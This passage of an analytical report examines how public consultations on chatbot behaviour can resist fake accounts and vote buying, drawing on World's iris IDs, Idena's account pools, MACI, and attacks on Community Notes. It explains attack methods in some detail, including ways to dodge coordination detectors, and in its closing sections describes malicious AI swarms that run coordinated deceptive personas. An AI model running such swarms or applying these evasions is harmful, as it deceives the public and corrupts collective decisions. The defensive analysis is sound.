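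Other authorities reached similar conclusions. The Philippine commission called the payments undue influence, according to GMA News' *NPC orders Tools for Humanity to stop operations over data privacy concerns*. BayLDA wrote that World gave the impression of wanting to buy people's iris codes, because it rewarded them for enrolling and then left them no control over the codes.

World told BayLDA that taking part is voluntary. Ryuji Wolf, who represents World in the Philippines, told the press that the company doesn't "store, sell, or purchase biometric data". The claim about storage is hard to reconcile with the system BayLDA examined, which stored each iris code in pieces. World maintains that the pieces are not personal data.

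Payment can't always invalidate consent, or paid surveys would be unlawful too. Paying for an iris scan is harder to justify because the person may be giving up control of the data for life in exchange for money that is soon spent. The Kenyan judge relied partly on how people might have felt, without evidence of how many felt pressured. But the finding that agents accepted terms on people's behalf seems enough to invalidate those people's consent, whether or not they felt pressured.

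With a ban on payment, public feedback loses a way to attract people who can't afford an unpaid trip to an enrolment site. An organiser could instead cover travel costs, or pay people for answering questions regardless of which identity check they choose.

### Can people delete their iris data?

World asked people to consent to the scan and to the comparison with earlier users, but not to storing their codes for comparison with later applicants. It stored the codes under "legitimate interest", a legal ground that requires no consent if the organisation's reasons outweigh the person's rights. People could therefore withdraw consent only between ticking the box and having their eyes scanned, which might be a few minutes. After that, World could keep the data for as long as the project lasted. BayLDA found this unlawful and misleading. Mercado&Consumo's *ANPD suspende coleta de íris em troca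 de criptomoedas* reports that Brazil's ANPD also objected that people couldn't delete their data.

World replied that basing storage on consent would "fatally defeat the purpose" of the system. Someone who deleted her code could enrol again, and a website that had banned her would not recognise her new credential. This is a problem for permanent bans, but less of one for a vote. If World cancelled her old credential when it deleted her code, she would still have only one valid credential, and the organiser could prevent a double vote the same way it would if she had lost her phone. World briefly offered deletion in April and May 2024.

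World withdrew the option when it began splitting each code between two companies, arguing that the pieces were no longer personal data. BayLDA disagreed because both companies had to follow the World foundation's instructions and both used Amazon's cloud service. World answered that its contracts forbade combining the pieces, but BayLDA pointed out that the foundation could change its instructions.

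World has since brought in outside organisations to hold the pieces. BayLDA had said that truly independent partners might change part of its analysis, but it also reasoned that the pieces are personal data because World uses them to check whether a particular person has already enrolled. That use stays the same however many organisations hold them.

### Who can't enrol

About 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues. A credential based on passports or national registers would exclude many of them at first. Refugees may struggle to get or keep one, and older people may find it confusing. Adler and colleagues also suggest that other kinds of issuer could give people without papers their first usable digital identity.

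An iris scan requires no identity documents, but it can exclude people in other ways. World's users must confirm that they are at least 18, so a company that required the Orb check could not consult anyone younger. Biometric checks also fail for some people, and India's system had to process roughly 1.8 million of them by hand. Regulators' orders exclude people too, and nobody in the Philippines can enrol while the order there is in force.

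### How unequal enrolment changes a result

Suppose a chatbot has 5,000 users in a city and 5,000 in the surrounding countryside. The company asks whether it should give detailed medical advice to people who say they can't reach a doctor. Forty per cent of city users and 64 per cent of country users are in favour. To vote, people need a credential from an office in the city, so 90 per cent of city users enrol but only 50 per cent of country users do. Everyone who enrols votes once and honestly.

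| | City | Countryside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| In favour | 2,000 | 3,200 | 5,200 (52%) |
| Enrolled | 4,500 | 2,500 | 7,000 |
| Enrolled and in favour | 1,800 | 1,600 | 3,400 (48.6%) |

The proposal loses although most users support it. With two groups of equal size and enrolment rates *a* and *b*, the result moves by

(a − b) / (2(a + b))

times the difference between the groups' opinions. Here that is one seventh of 24 points, or about 3.4 points. If both groups held the same views, unequal enrolment would do no harm to the result.

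Without the identity check, an attacker would need about 700 fake accounts, all voting against, to shift the result as much as the check does. If the company expected only 500 fake accounts, the check would distort the result more than the attack it was meant to stop.

The company could correct the imbalance by giving more weight to rural votes. If each rural voter stood for two users and each city voter for 1.11, support would return to 52 per cent. The company would need to know where voters live, although a zero-knowledge proof could reveal only their region. Weighting also helps attackers, because a fake account registered in the countryside would count 1.8 times as much as one in the city.

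Weighting works only if the people who enrolled hold the same views as those in their group who didn't. That is doubtful here, because someone who can't get to the enrolment office probably can't easily get to a doctor either. If 80 per cent of the rural users who didn't enrol were in favour, true support would be 56 per cent, but the weighted result would still be 52.

### Do anonymous credentials prevent identity checks or spread them?

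Adler and colleagues argue that if AI-run accounts overwhelm websites, institutions may demand people's legal identities. They cite a Chinese government proposal for a national system that links online activity to legal identities. A personhood credential would give websites a less invasive way to keep out fake accounts.

This argument is strongest where a site would otherwise ask for a passport. On a feedback form open to anyone, the credential adds a check where there was none, and even an optional check could become hard to refuse. Adler and colleagues expect that once trustworthy AI agents can prove that a real person is behind them, people will grow suspicious of agents that don't. Unverified people could face the same suspicion, and Adler and colleagues accept that readers may discount or dismiss what they say.

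Critics have mostly attacked particular issuers. Lohninger and Zimmermann's doubts are about Germany's planned wallet. BayLDA warned that the risks would be too large to estimate if one private organisation controlled a database of the world's irises. Nora Mbagathi, director of the Katiba Institute, which brought the Kenyan case, said that Africa in particular is treated as "an extractable data source". In its *Statement on the High Court Ruling Declaring Worldcoin’s Operations Illegal in Kenya* (2025), Amnesty International Kenya accuses World of targeting vulnerable communities with promises of financial inclusion. A credential that collected less data and paid nobody to enrol would answer some of these objections.

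Issuers would still have the power to exclude people, as Adler and colleagues also recognise. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, or block imports of the hardware needed to issue them. Services would gain power too. If a website bans someone by mistake today, they can usually open another account, but a website that requires credentials could keep them out permanently. Adler and colleagues call for audits, democratic oversight and a right to data deletion. They also suggest using credentials for optional extras rather than basic access.

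If there are several issuers, someone rejected by one can try another. This seems worth the few extra votes it allows in a consultation on a chatbot's political behaviour, especially if the only issuer would otherwise be a government that the chatbot might criticise.

### How people respond to credentials

There is little evidence about how the public would react to identity checks. *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust* (2025) describes 90-minute interviews with 23 people in the United States, the EU and the UK. Interviews like these can uncover misunderstandings and bad designs, but they cannot measure how many people would refuse to enrol. The participants were also unusually well prepared, since 87 per cent had a bachelor's degree, 65 per cent had a background in technology, and all had already used services that asked them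 to prove they were human.

The rush to enrol in Kenya is not much better evidence, since people may have enrolled only for the $50. An AI company could learn more by randomly assigning users to the same poll with or without a credential requirement and comparing who drops out.

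## What happens when verified people sell or hand over their votes?

Identity checks can't stop verified people from handing their votes to a single buyer. The best evidence of how this happens comes from Idena, a blockchain network (a public record that many computers keep jointly) launched in August 2019. Its founders wanted every person to have one account, one vote and an equal share of the network's rewards.

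### Idena's test for humans

Every one to three weeks, all of Idena's members take a test at the same time. They have two minutes to solve six puzzles made by other members. Each puzzle shows the same four pictures in two orders, and only one order forms a story, such as someone mixing flour into a dough, frying it and ending up with pancakes.

The shared start time meets Douceur's simultaneity condition because nobody can finish one account's test before starting another's. *Compressed to 0*, a study of the network's first three years by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, estimates from anecdotes that a few people could manage two accounts and very few could manage three. It also reports that no bots got through before May 2022.

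Bots would probably do better now. In *FLIP Reasoning Challenge*, Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer (2025) found that people solved 95.3 per cent of the puzzles, the best single AI model 77.9 per cent and a combination of 15 models 85.2 per cent. Members need 75 per cent for "verified" status, which lets them vote, and 92 per cent for "human" status. So even models that are now old, such as GPT-4 Turbo, could reach the 75 per cent mark.

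Idena also tried to stop people from selling their accounts. It locked 20 per cent of each account's rewards in the account, and anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw this money by closing the account. A seller who had kept a copy of the key could take the money after the sale and leave the buyer with nothing. The buyer would also have had to pass the test every few weeks. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, these measures discouraged sales, but people found they could rent accounts instead.

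### How the researchers traced the pools

The first sign of pooled accounts on Idena was that groups of accounts kept sending their rewards to the same address at the same time. The money then went to a currency exchange. Altered versions of Idena's software also appeared that let people take the test without seeing their account's key. In December 2020, a Russian operator admitted to running a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who took the tests for pay in local currency.

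In March 2021, Idena's members tried to get these pools to operate publicly. An account could now join a pool publicly, and the operator could run one computer for the whole pool without needing anyone's key. In return, each pool had only one vote.

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts, and found that the operators still seemed to have the members' keys. For example, accounts in the same pool joined or closed in quick succession. Members also handed over rewards they had earned before joining, when the operator had done nothing for them yet. Transfers of money between pools showed that some had the same owner, so the 31 pools belonged to 23 entities.

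By May 2022, these 23 entities made up less than 0.6 per cent of the separate entities on the network, but controlled at least 40 per cent of its accounts and about 48 per cent of its rewards. The three largest controlled 19 per cent of accounts and 24 per cent of rewards. The true totals may be higher, because the researchers did not examine another 84 pools of 15 to 100 accounts each, which together held 21.5 per cent of accounts.

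The evidence that operators had the keys is strong, but it is less certain that most members were "puppets", the researchers' term for people who didn't understand what they were giving up. Some may have knowingly let an operator hold their keys. The researchers doubt this because they found almost no advertising for such a service and no complaints from customers. Two operators with about 14 per cent of the accounts also confirmed that they paid people to take the tests, and a video from an Egyptian operator shows children taking part. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman own its currency, so they have more reason to play down the problem than to exaggerate it.

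Whether the members understood the arrangement hardly matters for a vote, since the operator could use their accounts either way. If each account had carried one vote, the 23 entities together could have blocked any change under the status-quo rules described earlier, because those rules fail once attackers hold a third of the votes.

Idena avoided this because each pool had only one vote.

| May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
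|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts outside pools | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| Small pools (up to 15 accounts) | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| Larger pools | 61% | 70% | 2% |

This worked because the operators wanted money more than votes, so they gave up votes to lower their costs. Someone who wanted to change a vote's result would have kept the accounts out of any declared pool.

### Why people handed over their accounts

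An account typically earned $14 per round for about 15 minutes of work, though the amount ranged from $1.60 to $98 with the price of Idena's currency. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median wage at $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, where two of the largest operators worked. An operator who paid an Indonesian the median wage for those 15 minutes would have spent 18 cents and kept $13.82. The actual payments are unknown, but operators could have paid well above the local rate and still made a profit.

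Members had reasons to accept. To collect the full reward alone, they had to keep a computer running all the time, update its software and exchange an obscure currency for money they could spend. *IIP-5* (midenaio, 2022), a proposal to change Idena's rules, puts the cost of renting a suitable computer at $7 to $10 a month, which was more than a typical member earned by running one.

The 2021 reform made pools even more profitable. Let *a* be the number of accounts in a pool, *c* and *m* the rewards per account from the tests and from running the network, *t* the cost of each person's time, and *n* the cost of one computer. The operator's profit rose from

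a × (c + m − t − n) to a × (c + m − t) − n.

At $8 a month per computer, the monthly bill for 500 accounts fell from $4,000 for 500 computers to $8 for one. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts in pools of more than 15 rose from 22 to 61 per cent.

An AI company could create the same incentive by paying people to take part in a consultation. If the payment is worth much more in Jakarta than in San Francisco, somebody can make a living by recruiting participants in Jakarta and keeping most of the money. The recruiter might not care about chatbots but would still control hundreds of votes and could sell them.

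### What happened to Idena

Idena peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022. By July it had about 11,000, some 8,000 of which belonged to roughly 40 large pools. Members outside the pools still had most of the votes, and they used them to change how the network paid rewards. *IIP-4* (midenaio, 2022) and then IIP-5 tied part of the reward to the amount of currency each account had locked up, raised to the power of 0.9. Pools had mostly cashed out their rewards, so they had little locked up. In a simulation of IIP-5, people running their own computers received 21.6 per cent of the rewards for running the network, up from 5.5 per cent, while the large pools' direct share fell from 47 to 32 per cent.

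But this is another concave rule, so it still favours anyone who splits their money between accounts. The same sum divided among *k* accounts earns k^0.1 times as much as it would in one, or about 1.9 times as much for 500 accounts. The proposal acknowledges that pools could earn more this way, and uses an exponent of 0.9 partly to limit the advantage. With a square root, 500 accounts would earn about 22 times as much as one.

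Two of the three largest groups of pools closed after these and later changes. That suggests the new rules made renting accounts less profitable, although some operators may have just stopped declaring their pools. Idena was still running in March 2025, when it applied to Gitcoin, a funding programme for open-source software. Human Passport combines several kinds of evidence into a score for how likely someone is to be a unique human. In January 2026, its *Idena Stamp (Retired)* announced that an Idena account no longer counted towards that score. Idena's *Validated identities* still says that an Idena identity "can not be bought and sold". That may be nearly true of outright sales, but it is misleading about who controlled the accounts in 2022.

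### The market for World IDs

In May 2023, sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites were also offering verified World accounts from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* reports that prices were below $30 and that nobody had established whether the accounts were genuine or worked. World denied having a problem with black-market iris scans, though it had detected several hundred cases of fraud.

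The company responded by revising its sign-up process and replacing fixed QR codes with ones that change, according to The Block. It also said that people could reclaim an account by returning to an Orb. Like Idena's locked money, this would give buyers reason to worry that the seller might take the account back. The company admitted that these precautions were incomplete, and Ohlhaver and colleagues note that people still couldn't reclaim accounts in December 2023.

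Another countermeasure is for the voter's phone to check her face before each vote against a picture from her enrolment. World's white paper proposed this but noted that the company can't fully trust a user's phone, since the user might alter the app or feed it false pictures.

Even a face check that works perfectly before every poll can't stop vote buying, because the seller can show her face and then vote as instructed. The check does make a long campaign more expensive. Without it, someone who buys an account for $30 and uses it in 100 polls pays 30 cents a vote. With it, the buyer must find and pay the seller again for each poll. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that renting people's time is the buyer's next best option once accounts become hard to sell, so a market in stolen or sold accounts may be a sign of weak protection.

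### What it costs to buy a result

The cost of buying a result is roughly the number of votes needed times the price of each. In the opening example, honest voters preferred one option by 4,900 to 4,600, so an attacker using fake accounts would need 301 of them to reverse the result. Bribing 151 people who would otherwise have voted for the leading option would also be enough, because each bribe moves a vote from one side to the other.

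Prices for fake or stolen accounts vary with the check the accounts have to pass. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language shop that sells Gmail accounts from about $1.37. A scan of a real person's identity document with a matching selfie costs about as much as a takeaway meal, according to Biometric Update's *Dark web identity trading in cheap full identity packs undermine biometric security*. The table compares some of these prices with what a real person might charge. The $25 figure comes from the earlier example of AI-made identity cards, in which one attempt in 50 got through.

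| What the attacker pays for | Price per vote | Cost of 301 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes at Indonesia's median wage | $0.18 | $54 |
| A Gmail account | $1.37 | $412 |
| A real person, at the usual rate for an online survey | $1.50 | $452 |
| A real person, at Idena's median reward | $14 | $4,214 |
| An account opened with an AI-made identity card | $25 | $7,525 |
| A World ID, at the highest price reported in 2023 | $30 | $9,030 |

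These are rough figures. The wage in the first row leaves out the cost of finding and managing 301 people, any of whom might tell a journalist. An attacker can also use the same Gmail account or World ID in several polls, but has to pay a rented person each time.

A stricter identity check makes fake accounts more expensive, but it barely affects the price of a real person's vote, because that person has already passed the check. Once a fake account costs more than a real vote, attackers will buy real votes instead, and tightening the check further will help the organiser very little. In a poll on a chatbot's manners, where most people don't care much about the result, a real vote might cost only a dollar or two. To protect the poll further, the organiser has to make bought votes less useful to the buyer.

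### Votes that nobody can prove

A voting system is receipt-free if voters can't prove to anyone how they voted, even if they want to, so a buyer has little reason to pay them. Coercion resistance is a stronger property, which lets a voter appear to obey someone who gives her orders during the vote, such as to hand over her key or not to vote, and still vote as she likes without that person finding out.

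Anonymous credentials don't provide either property by themselves. In the earlier example, the site might publish each vote beside its code so that people can check the count. Maria could then give her secret number *k* to a buyer, who could calculate her code and look up her vote. The site could publish only the totals, but then the public would have to trust its count.

Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI) is a way to prevent this while keeping the count open to public scrutiny. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* (2019). Votes on a blockchain are normally public, so voters can easily show a briber how they voted, according to *Welcome to MACI* by PSE, the team that develops the software. In MACI, voters send encrypted messages to a coordinator, who counts the votes. Suppose a buyer offers Maria $5 to vote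 that the chatbot should give its opinion, but she would rather it laid out the main positions.

1. Before the vote, Maria registers a key, A. The coordinator will accept only messages signed with her current key.
2. She secretly sends an encrypted message, signed with A, that replaces A with a new key, B.
3. She then writes a vote for giving an opinion, signs it with A and sends it. She shows the buyer what she wrote and where its encrypted copy appears on the public record.
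4. Later she sends a vote for laying out the positions, signed with B.
5. When voting ends, the coordinator decrypts all the messages and applies them in order. The vote signed with A is invalid, because B had already replaced it, so only the vote signed with B counts.
6. The coordinator publishes the total with a zero-knowledge proof that it follows from the messages and the rules. The proof doesn't reveal which messages were valid.

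The buyer has seen a real message with a real signature, but Maria can't prove that she hadn't already replaced the key. He also can't find her other messages in the public record, because they are encrypted and nothing links them to her. *MACI research problems* notes that voters may send them from any Ethereum account. She can take his $5 and vote against him. A buyer who understands this will offer less or give up.

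### Who must be honest

The scheme depends on the coordinator, who can read every vote and could tell the buyer that Maria cheated him. PSE calls this one of MACI's long-standing problems. But even a dishonest coordinator can't censor votes or tamper with the count, according to *Minimum Anti-Collusion Infrastructure*, the specification for an early version by WhiteHat, Tan and colleagues.

An AI company that consults the public about its own chatbot would be a poor coordinator, because it would see how each key voted on the company's proposals. It could appoint an outside body, preferably one with no interest in the result. *Adding anonymization to MACI* proposes letting a voter retire her key and prove anonymously that she is entitled to another, so that even a malicious coordinator couldn't match votes to people. Protection against bribery would still depend on the coordinator. PSE lists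 feedback systems as one use for MACI, and lists removing the trusted coordinator as future work.

### When the buyer holds the key

MACI also assumes that each voter controls her own key. This assumption failed at Idena, where some operators created the keys themselves and gave people software that hid the keys. If a buyer registers key A and Maria never sees it, she can't replace it with B. She only shows up for the identity check, and he casts the vote. The result is the same if she registers on a phone he controls, because he can see every key and message on it.

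Buterin's original proposal discouraged key sharing by requiring each voter to pay a deposit that anyone else with her key could steal. Ohlhaver and colleagues compare this to Idena's locked rewards, which made selling an account risky but did not help members who never had the key.

A voter could also get around receipt-freeness by locking her key inside a secure chip that signs only the votes a buyer wants, and proving to the buyer that she has done so. To counter this, researchers have designed a test in which she must prove that she can use the key however she likes. But as Ohlhaver and colleagues point out, the test shows only that somebody can use the key freely, and that person could be the pool operator.

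An issuer could let people who have lost control of their key come back in person, alone, and register a new one, which would cancel anyone else's copy of the old key. This would help someone whose boss or husband had taken her credential, or who had given it up before learning what it was for. It would not stop a willing seller, who has no reason to go back.

Buyers can also pay without checking anyone's vote. A company could promise $5 to each of 500 people if its preferred option wins. Any one of them could vote against that option and still collect the money if it won, but people who don't care how the chatbot behaves would have no reason to vote against it.

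## Can coordinated voting be told apart from genuine agreement?

When accounts vote suspiciously alike, an organiser may not be able to tell why from the record of votes alone. The accounts may be fake, rented or held by bribed voters, all of which vote as somebody else wants. They may also belong to union members who voted as their union asked, or to strangers who agree with each other.

In June 2025, the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area rejected proposed clean-heat rules by 7 votes to 5, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that a consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, an AI-powered campaigning platform, to deliver the comments. CiviClick's chief executive said it had contacted more than half a million people, according to GovTech. That would be a response rate of about 4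 per cent, which is believable for a real campaign. But CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General* (2026) reports that when the regulator's staff contacted a sample of the supposed commenters, at least three said they had not submitted comments. The total number of comments and those three replies cannot show how many of the other comments were genuine.

### What detectors look for

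*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) lists the usual signs of coordination on social media, such as identical text, matching posting times, and groups of accounts that promote the same links or hashtags. A feedback site can also look for shared devices and for accounts that give the same answers to many questions. Detection software typically links accounts that behave alike, then searches the resulting network for tight clusters.

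All these signals can have innocent causes. If a union emails its members at nine o'clock, many of them will vote by ten. People who use the same library share its computers. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025), a study of TikTok, found clusters that included the open campaign of a political party, Volt, as well as people who had probably used a party's hashtag to criticise it.

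A tight cluster is weak evidence of coordination on its own, because the usual methods find clusters even in random data. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) tested several methods on 26 known influence operations. The methods found groups of accounts that acted together far more than chance would explain, but those groups were not always the operation.

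They argue that a detector must first estimate how often independent people would act together anyway. That estimate depends on assumptions about how independent people behave. If the model assumes they post at random times, two accounts that are both busy at breakfast look coordinated. A better model preserves each account's daily routine, and another allows for everyone reacting to the same viral post. Switching models changed whether most kinds of coordination counted as easy, hard or impossible to detect.

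### Agreeing on 48 of 50 questions

Suppose two accounts give the same answer to 48 of 50 yes-or-no questions. If the public is evenly split on every question and the answers are unrelated, two independent people have a 50 per cent chance of agreeing on each one. The chance that they agree on at least 48 is

(1 + 50 + 1,225) / 2⁵⁰,

or about one in 880 billion. (The numbers in brackets count the ways to disagree on no questions, one or two.) A poll of 10,000 people has about 50 million pairs, so even one such match would be very suspicious.

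Now suppose that 95 per cent of people give the same answer to each question. Two independent people then agree on each one with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and their chance of agreeing on at least 48 rises to 13 per cent. About 6.7 million of the 50 million pairs would match this closely without coordination.

Agreement is strong evidence of coordination only on questions that divide people, and only if a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answers to the others. Suppose 300 nurses each follow their union's advice 95 per cent of the time, on 50 questions that split the public evenly. Any two of them have a 13 per cent chance of matching on 48 or more, so about 6,000 pairs would match that closely. For two people answering independently and at random, the chance would be one in 880 billion. A religious minority with distinctive views could produce the same pattern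 without an organiser, and so could AI proxies that run on the same model.

A careful attacker can easily avoid this test. The 500 accounts in the opening example need to agree only on whether the chatbot should give its opinion. If they answer the other 49 questions at random, two of them will typically match on 25 or 26 answers, much as strangers would. The test would then miss these accounts, even though it would flag the nurses. It works better against someone who wants to change the result on many questions at once.

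Small groups are also harder to find. Iannucci and colleagues give each pair of accounts a score that averages zero if the two are independent. For a group of *k* accounts among *n*, they calculate how high the group's average score must be before any test can reliably detect it. The limit is roughly the smaller of

√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)) and √2 × n/k².

Among 10,000 accounts, the limit is about 0.06 for a group of 500 and 1.2 for a group of ten. Combining four independent and equally strong signals, such as timing and shared links, halves these limits. The formula assumes pairs are statistically independent of one another, so it is only a rough guide for real polls.

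### Giving less weight to agreement

An organiser who can't tell why people agree can give less weight to agreement itself, which limits an attacker's gains without requiring proof against anyone. The best-developed examples come from quadratic funding, in which a sponsor adds money to donations from the public. If *n* people give amounts c₁ to cₙ, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

in total, and the sponsor pays whatever the donors didn't. One person who gives $1,000 attracts no subsidy. Ten people who give $100 each bring the total to $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,000. (If the sponsor's fund is too small, all the subsidies shrink in proportion.) An attacker with ten accounts would get the same $9,000, and *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), the paper that set out the formula, calls collusion and fraud its central vulnerabilities.

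Buterin proposed a remedy in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*. The standard subsidy is the same as paying 2√(cᵢcⱼ) for every pair of donors. In the example, that is $200 for each of 45 pairs. Buterin would multiply each pair's payment by

M / (M + T),

where *T* is the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over all the projects that both people support, and *M* is a number the organiser chooses. If *M* is 25, each pair in the group of ten has a *T* of 100 and keeps a fifth of its payment, so the subsidy falls to $1,800. Larger donations hardly help. If all ten gave $10,000, the standard formula would pay $900,000, while this one would pay $2,244 and could never pay them more than $2,250. Ten strangers who each give $1 and have no other project in common lose only 4 per cent.

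The maximum an attacker can collect grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts, so 500 accounts could in theory yield up to $6.2 million. Pairwise discounting therefore works only if accounts are hard to get.

Cluster-based matching compares groups of donors instead of pairs of donors. For any two groups, the software adds up the donations from people who belong only to the first, does the same for the second, multiplies the two totals and takes the square root. It does this for every pair of groups, in both orders, and adds up the results. If someone belongs to several groups, only part of their donation counts in each. The table shows the outcome when ten people each give $100 to one project.

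| Rule | Subsidy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | $9,000 | None |
| Pairwise discount, *M* = 25 | $1,800 | 80% |
| Clusters: ten separate groups | $9,000 | None |
| Clusters: two groups of five | $1,000 | 89% |
| Clusters: all in one group | $0 | 100% |

*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) reports that after this method was introduced in late 2023, organisers chose it, or a blend of it with the standard formula, in 32 of 38 Gitcoin funding rounds. All eight organisers interviewed for the paper thought it distributed money better, although the interviewers had designed it. Four of the organisers worried that it gave people less reason to take part.

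Gitcoin knows little about its donors, so it treats everyone who gave to the same project as a group. Ten people who support exactly the same projects therefore attract no subsidy from one another's donations, even if they chose independently. One organiser said the method had already penalised people who reached the same conclusion independently. An attacker can avoid the penalty by varying the donations made from each account. If each of the ten accounts also gave $100 to a different project, they would count as partly belonging to ten separate groups under the published formula, and the subsidy would rise from nothing to $4,500.

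Supporters of these methods defend the penalty on like-minded people. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, argue that natural and planned coordination are mathematically the same, and that a project deserves more money if its supporters are diverse. Buterin adds that close-knit groups need less help because they already have ways to cooperate. His argument is reasonable for funding, since a church can collect money from its own members. Miller, Kanich and Weyl (2024), in *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design*, also suggest the method for public decisions about AI alignment, where the argument is weaker because a minority that loses a vote on a chatbot's rules can't write its own rules for the same chatbot.

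Discounting can also limit how far a group floods a debate with its own arguments. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, simulated polls in which software chose the arguments each voter saw. Without an attack, voters saw 81 per cent of the reasons in play. Flooding cut this to 34 per cent, or 44 per cent if the software adjusted for how many different authors were behind the links between arguments. Attackers who signed one another's links to get around the adjustment lost influence. The adjustment works without accusing anyone, but it recovered only about a fifth of the loss.

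### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, deliberately rewards agreement between opponents. Users write short notes about misleading posts and rate one another's notes. A simple majority of "helpful" ratings isn't enough to publish a note. The software models each rating as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ,

where μ is the average rating and iᵤ is how generous the user tends to be. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a single scale of opinion, which usually corresponds to political leaning. What remains, iₙ, measures how helpful the note is to people across that scale, and it normally has to exceed 0.40 for X to show the note. If a thousand people on one side love a note and the other side dislikes it, the software attributes the praise to shared opinions and iₙ stays low.

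A thousand fake accounts on one side would therefore achieve little. But the software works out users' positions from their past ratings, so an attacker can make accounts appear to disagree and then have them all support the same note. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues simulated this attack in *Gaming Consensus* (2026), using X's published data. With fewer than ten extra ratings each, 7 to 10.7 per cent of notes with below-median scores crossed the threshold, depending on how extreme the fake users' positions could be. The attack lifted none of the notes that raters had clearly judged unhelpful. The researchers estimate that it would cost $30.50 per note, almost all of it for phone plans to verify ten accounts.

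Four of the study's authors work on Community Notes. The simulation left out X's other safeguards, including a filter for accounts that keep rating the same notes together. X has since added another safeguard, which recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested, and doesn't show the note if the two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1 per cent of users, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, at a cost of about $3,000. This safeguard uses the advantage of random selection described earlier, and doesn't penalise people for agreeing.

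Attackers can also hide good notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's software on 10,750 simulated raters, some of whom marked down every helpful note from one side. Once these raters made up 5 to 20 per cent of the total, depending on how biased and divided the others were, almost none of that side's helpful notes appeared, while the other side's notes were unaffected. X's filter for unreliable raters compares their ratings with the system's decisions, so it fails when there are enough bad raters to change those decisions. The study tested only the core of the system, and real raters may behave differently.

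If an AI company used this method to choose a chatbot's rules, minorities could lose out even with no attacker. Suppose members of a small religion want the chatbot to stop joking about their rituals, and most other people see no harm in the jokes. The software might treat the request as a one-sided opinion and give it a low score, so the group's votes would have very little effect.

### Malicious AI swarms

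Detectors look for accounts that behave alike, and language models make it easier for coordinated accounts to avoid doing so. *TeleTwin* (2026) makes this point about one of the older signs of a spam campaign, many accounts pushing the same content at the same time. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known warning in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which appeared in *Science* in 2026. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities, pursue shared goals in varied words, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

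They predict that one adversary could run thousands of such personas. The agents could join communities, test which messages work and make it look as if people on opposite sides agree. This would be a serious problem for methods like Community Notes, which treat such agreement as a sign of quality. The swarms could also flood the web with text that later AI models learn from.

Their evidence mostly covers separate parts of this threat. They cite experiments in which language models changed people's beliefs, deepfakes in several 2024 election campaigns, and a pro-Kremlin network of websites apparently built to feed AI models. They describe no real swarm with all five features. They also mention that Russia's human-run Twitter campaign in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They present the harms as conditional, which seems right.

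Cases reported since then look more like people using AI as a tool. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets. Much coordination is also still unsophisticated. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) studied 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X and found them to be as its title describes. But researchers find crude campaigns more easily than sophisticated ones, so these cases are weak evidence of how many swarms have gone unnoticed.

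Schroeder and colleagues recommend monitoring constantly for unusual coordination, with public audits, and testing detectors against simulated swarms. They also want ways for people to prove they are human while staying anonymous, and an international network of researchers to investigate incidents. They admit that genuine grassroots campaigns often come in sudden bursts too, and that attackers could train swarms to imitate them. They don't think anyone can prevent manipulation completely, so they aim to make it more expensive and easier to discover.

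### Real people with messages written by AI

Proof of personhood would stop a swarm that couldn't get credentials, but not the "cyborg propaganda" that *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes. An organiser sends an instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill. AI turns it into thousands of different messages, each in the style of a particular supporter, who posts it from their own account. Software tracks the public's reactions and adjusts the next instruction. Every account belongs to a real person, and the messages can all be different.

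Parts of this already exist. Kunst and colleagues cite reporting on LogiVote, a product that writes a different comment for each user to post, with confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. They also cite leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm that profiles political targets and produces propaganda on a large scale. Some of their other evidence comes from companies' advertising, which may exaggerate what the products can do.

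They consider two views of the practice. On the first, it is manipulation because the public believes it is hearing many independent people when one hidden organiser chose the message, and this matters more than whether AI wrote the words. On the second, it is a kind of union that lets people whose posts would otherwise go unnoticed combine their influence, and helps those who write badly express opinions they really hold. Under a repressive government, posting at the same time as thousands of others may also be safer than posting alone.

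Kunst and colleagues accept the second view only if four conditions hold:

- Poor groups can use the tools on much the same terms as rich ones.
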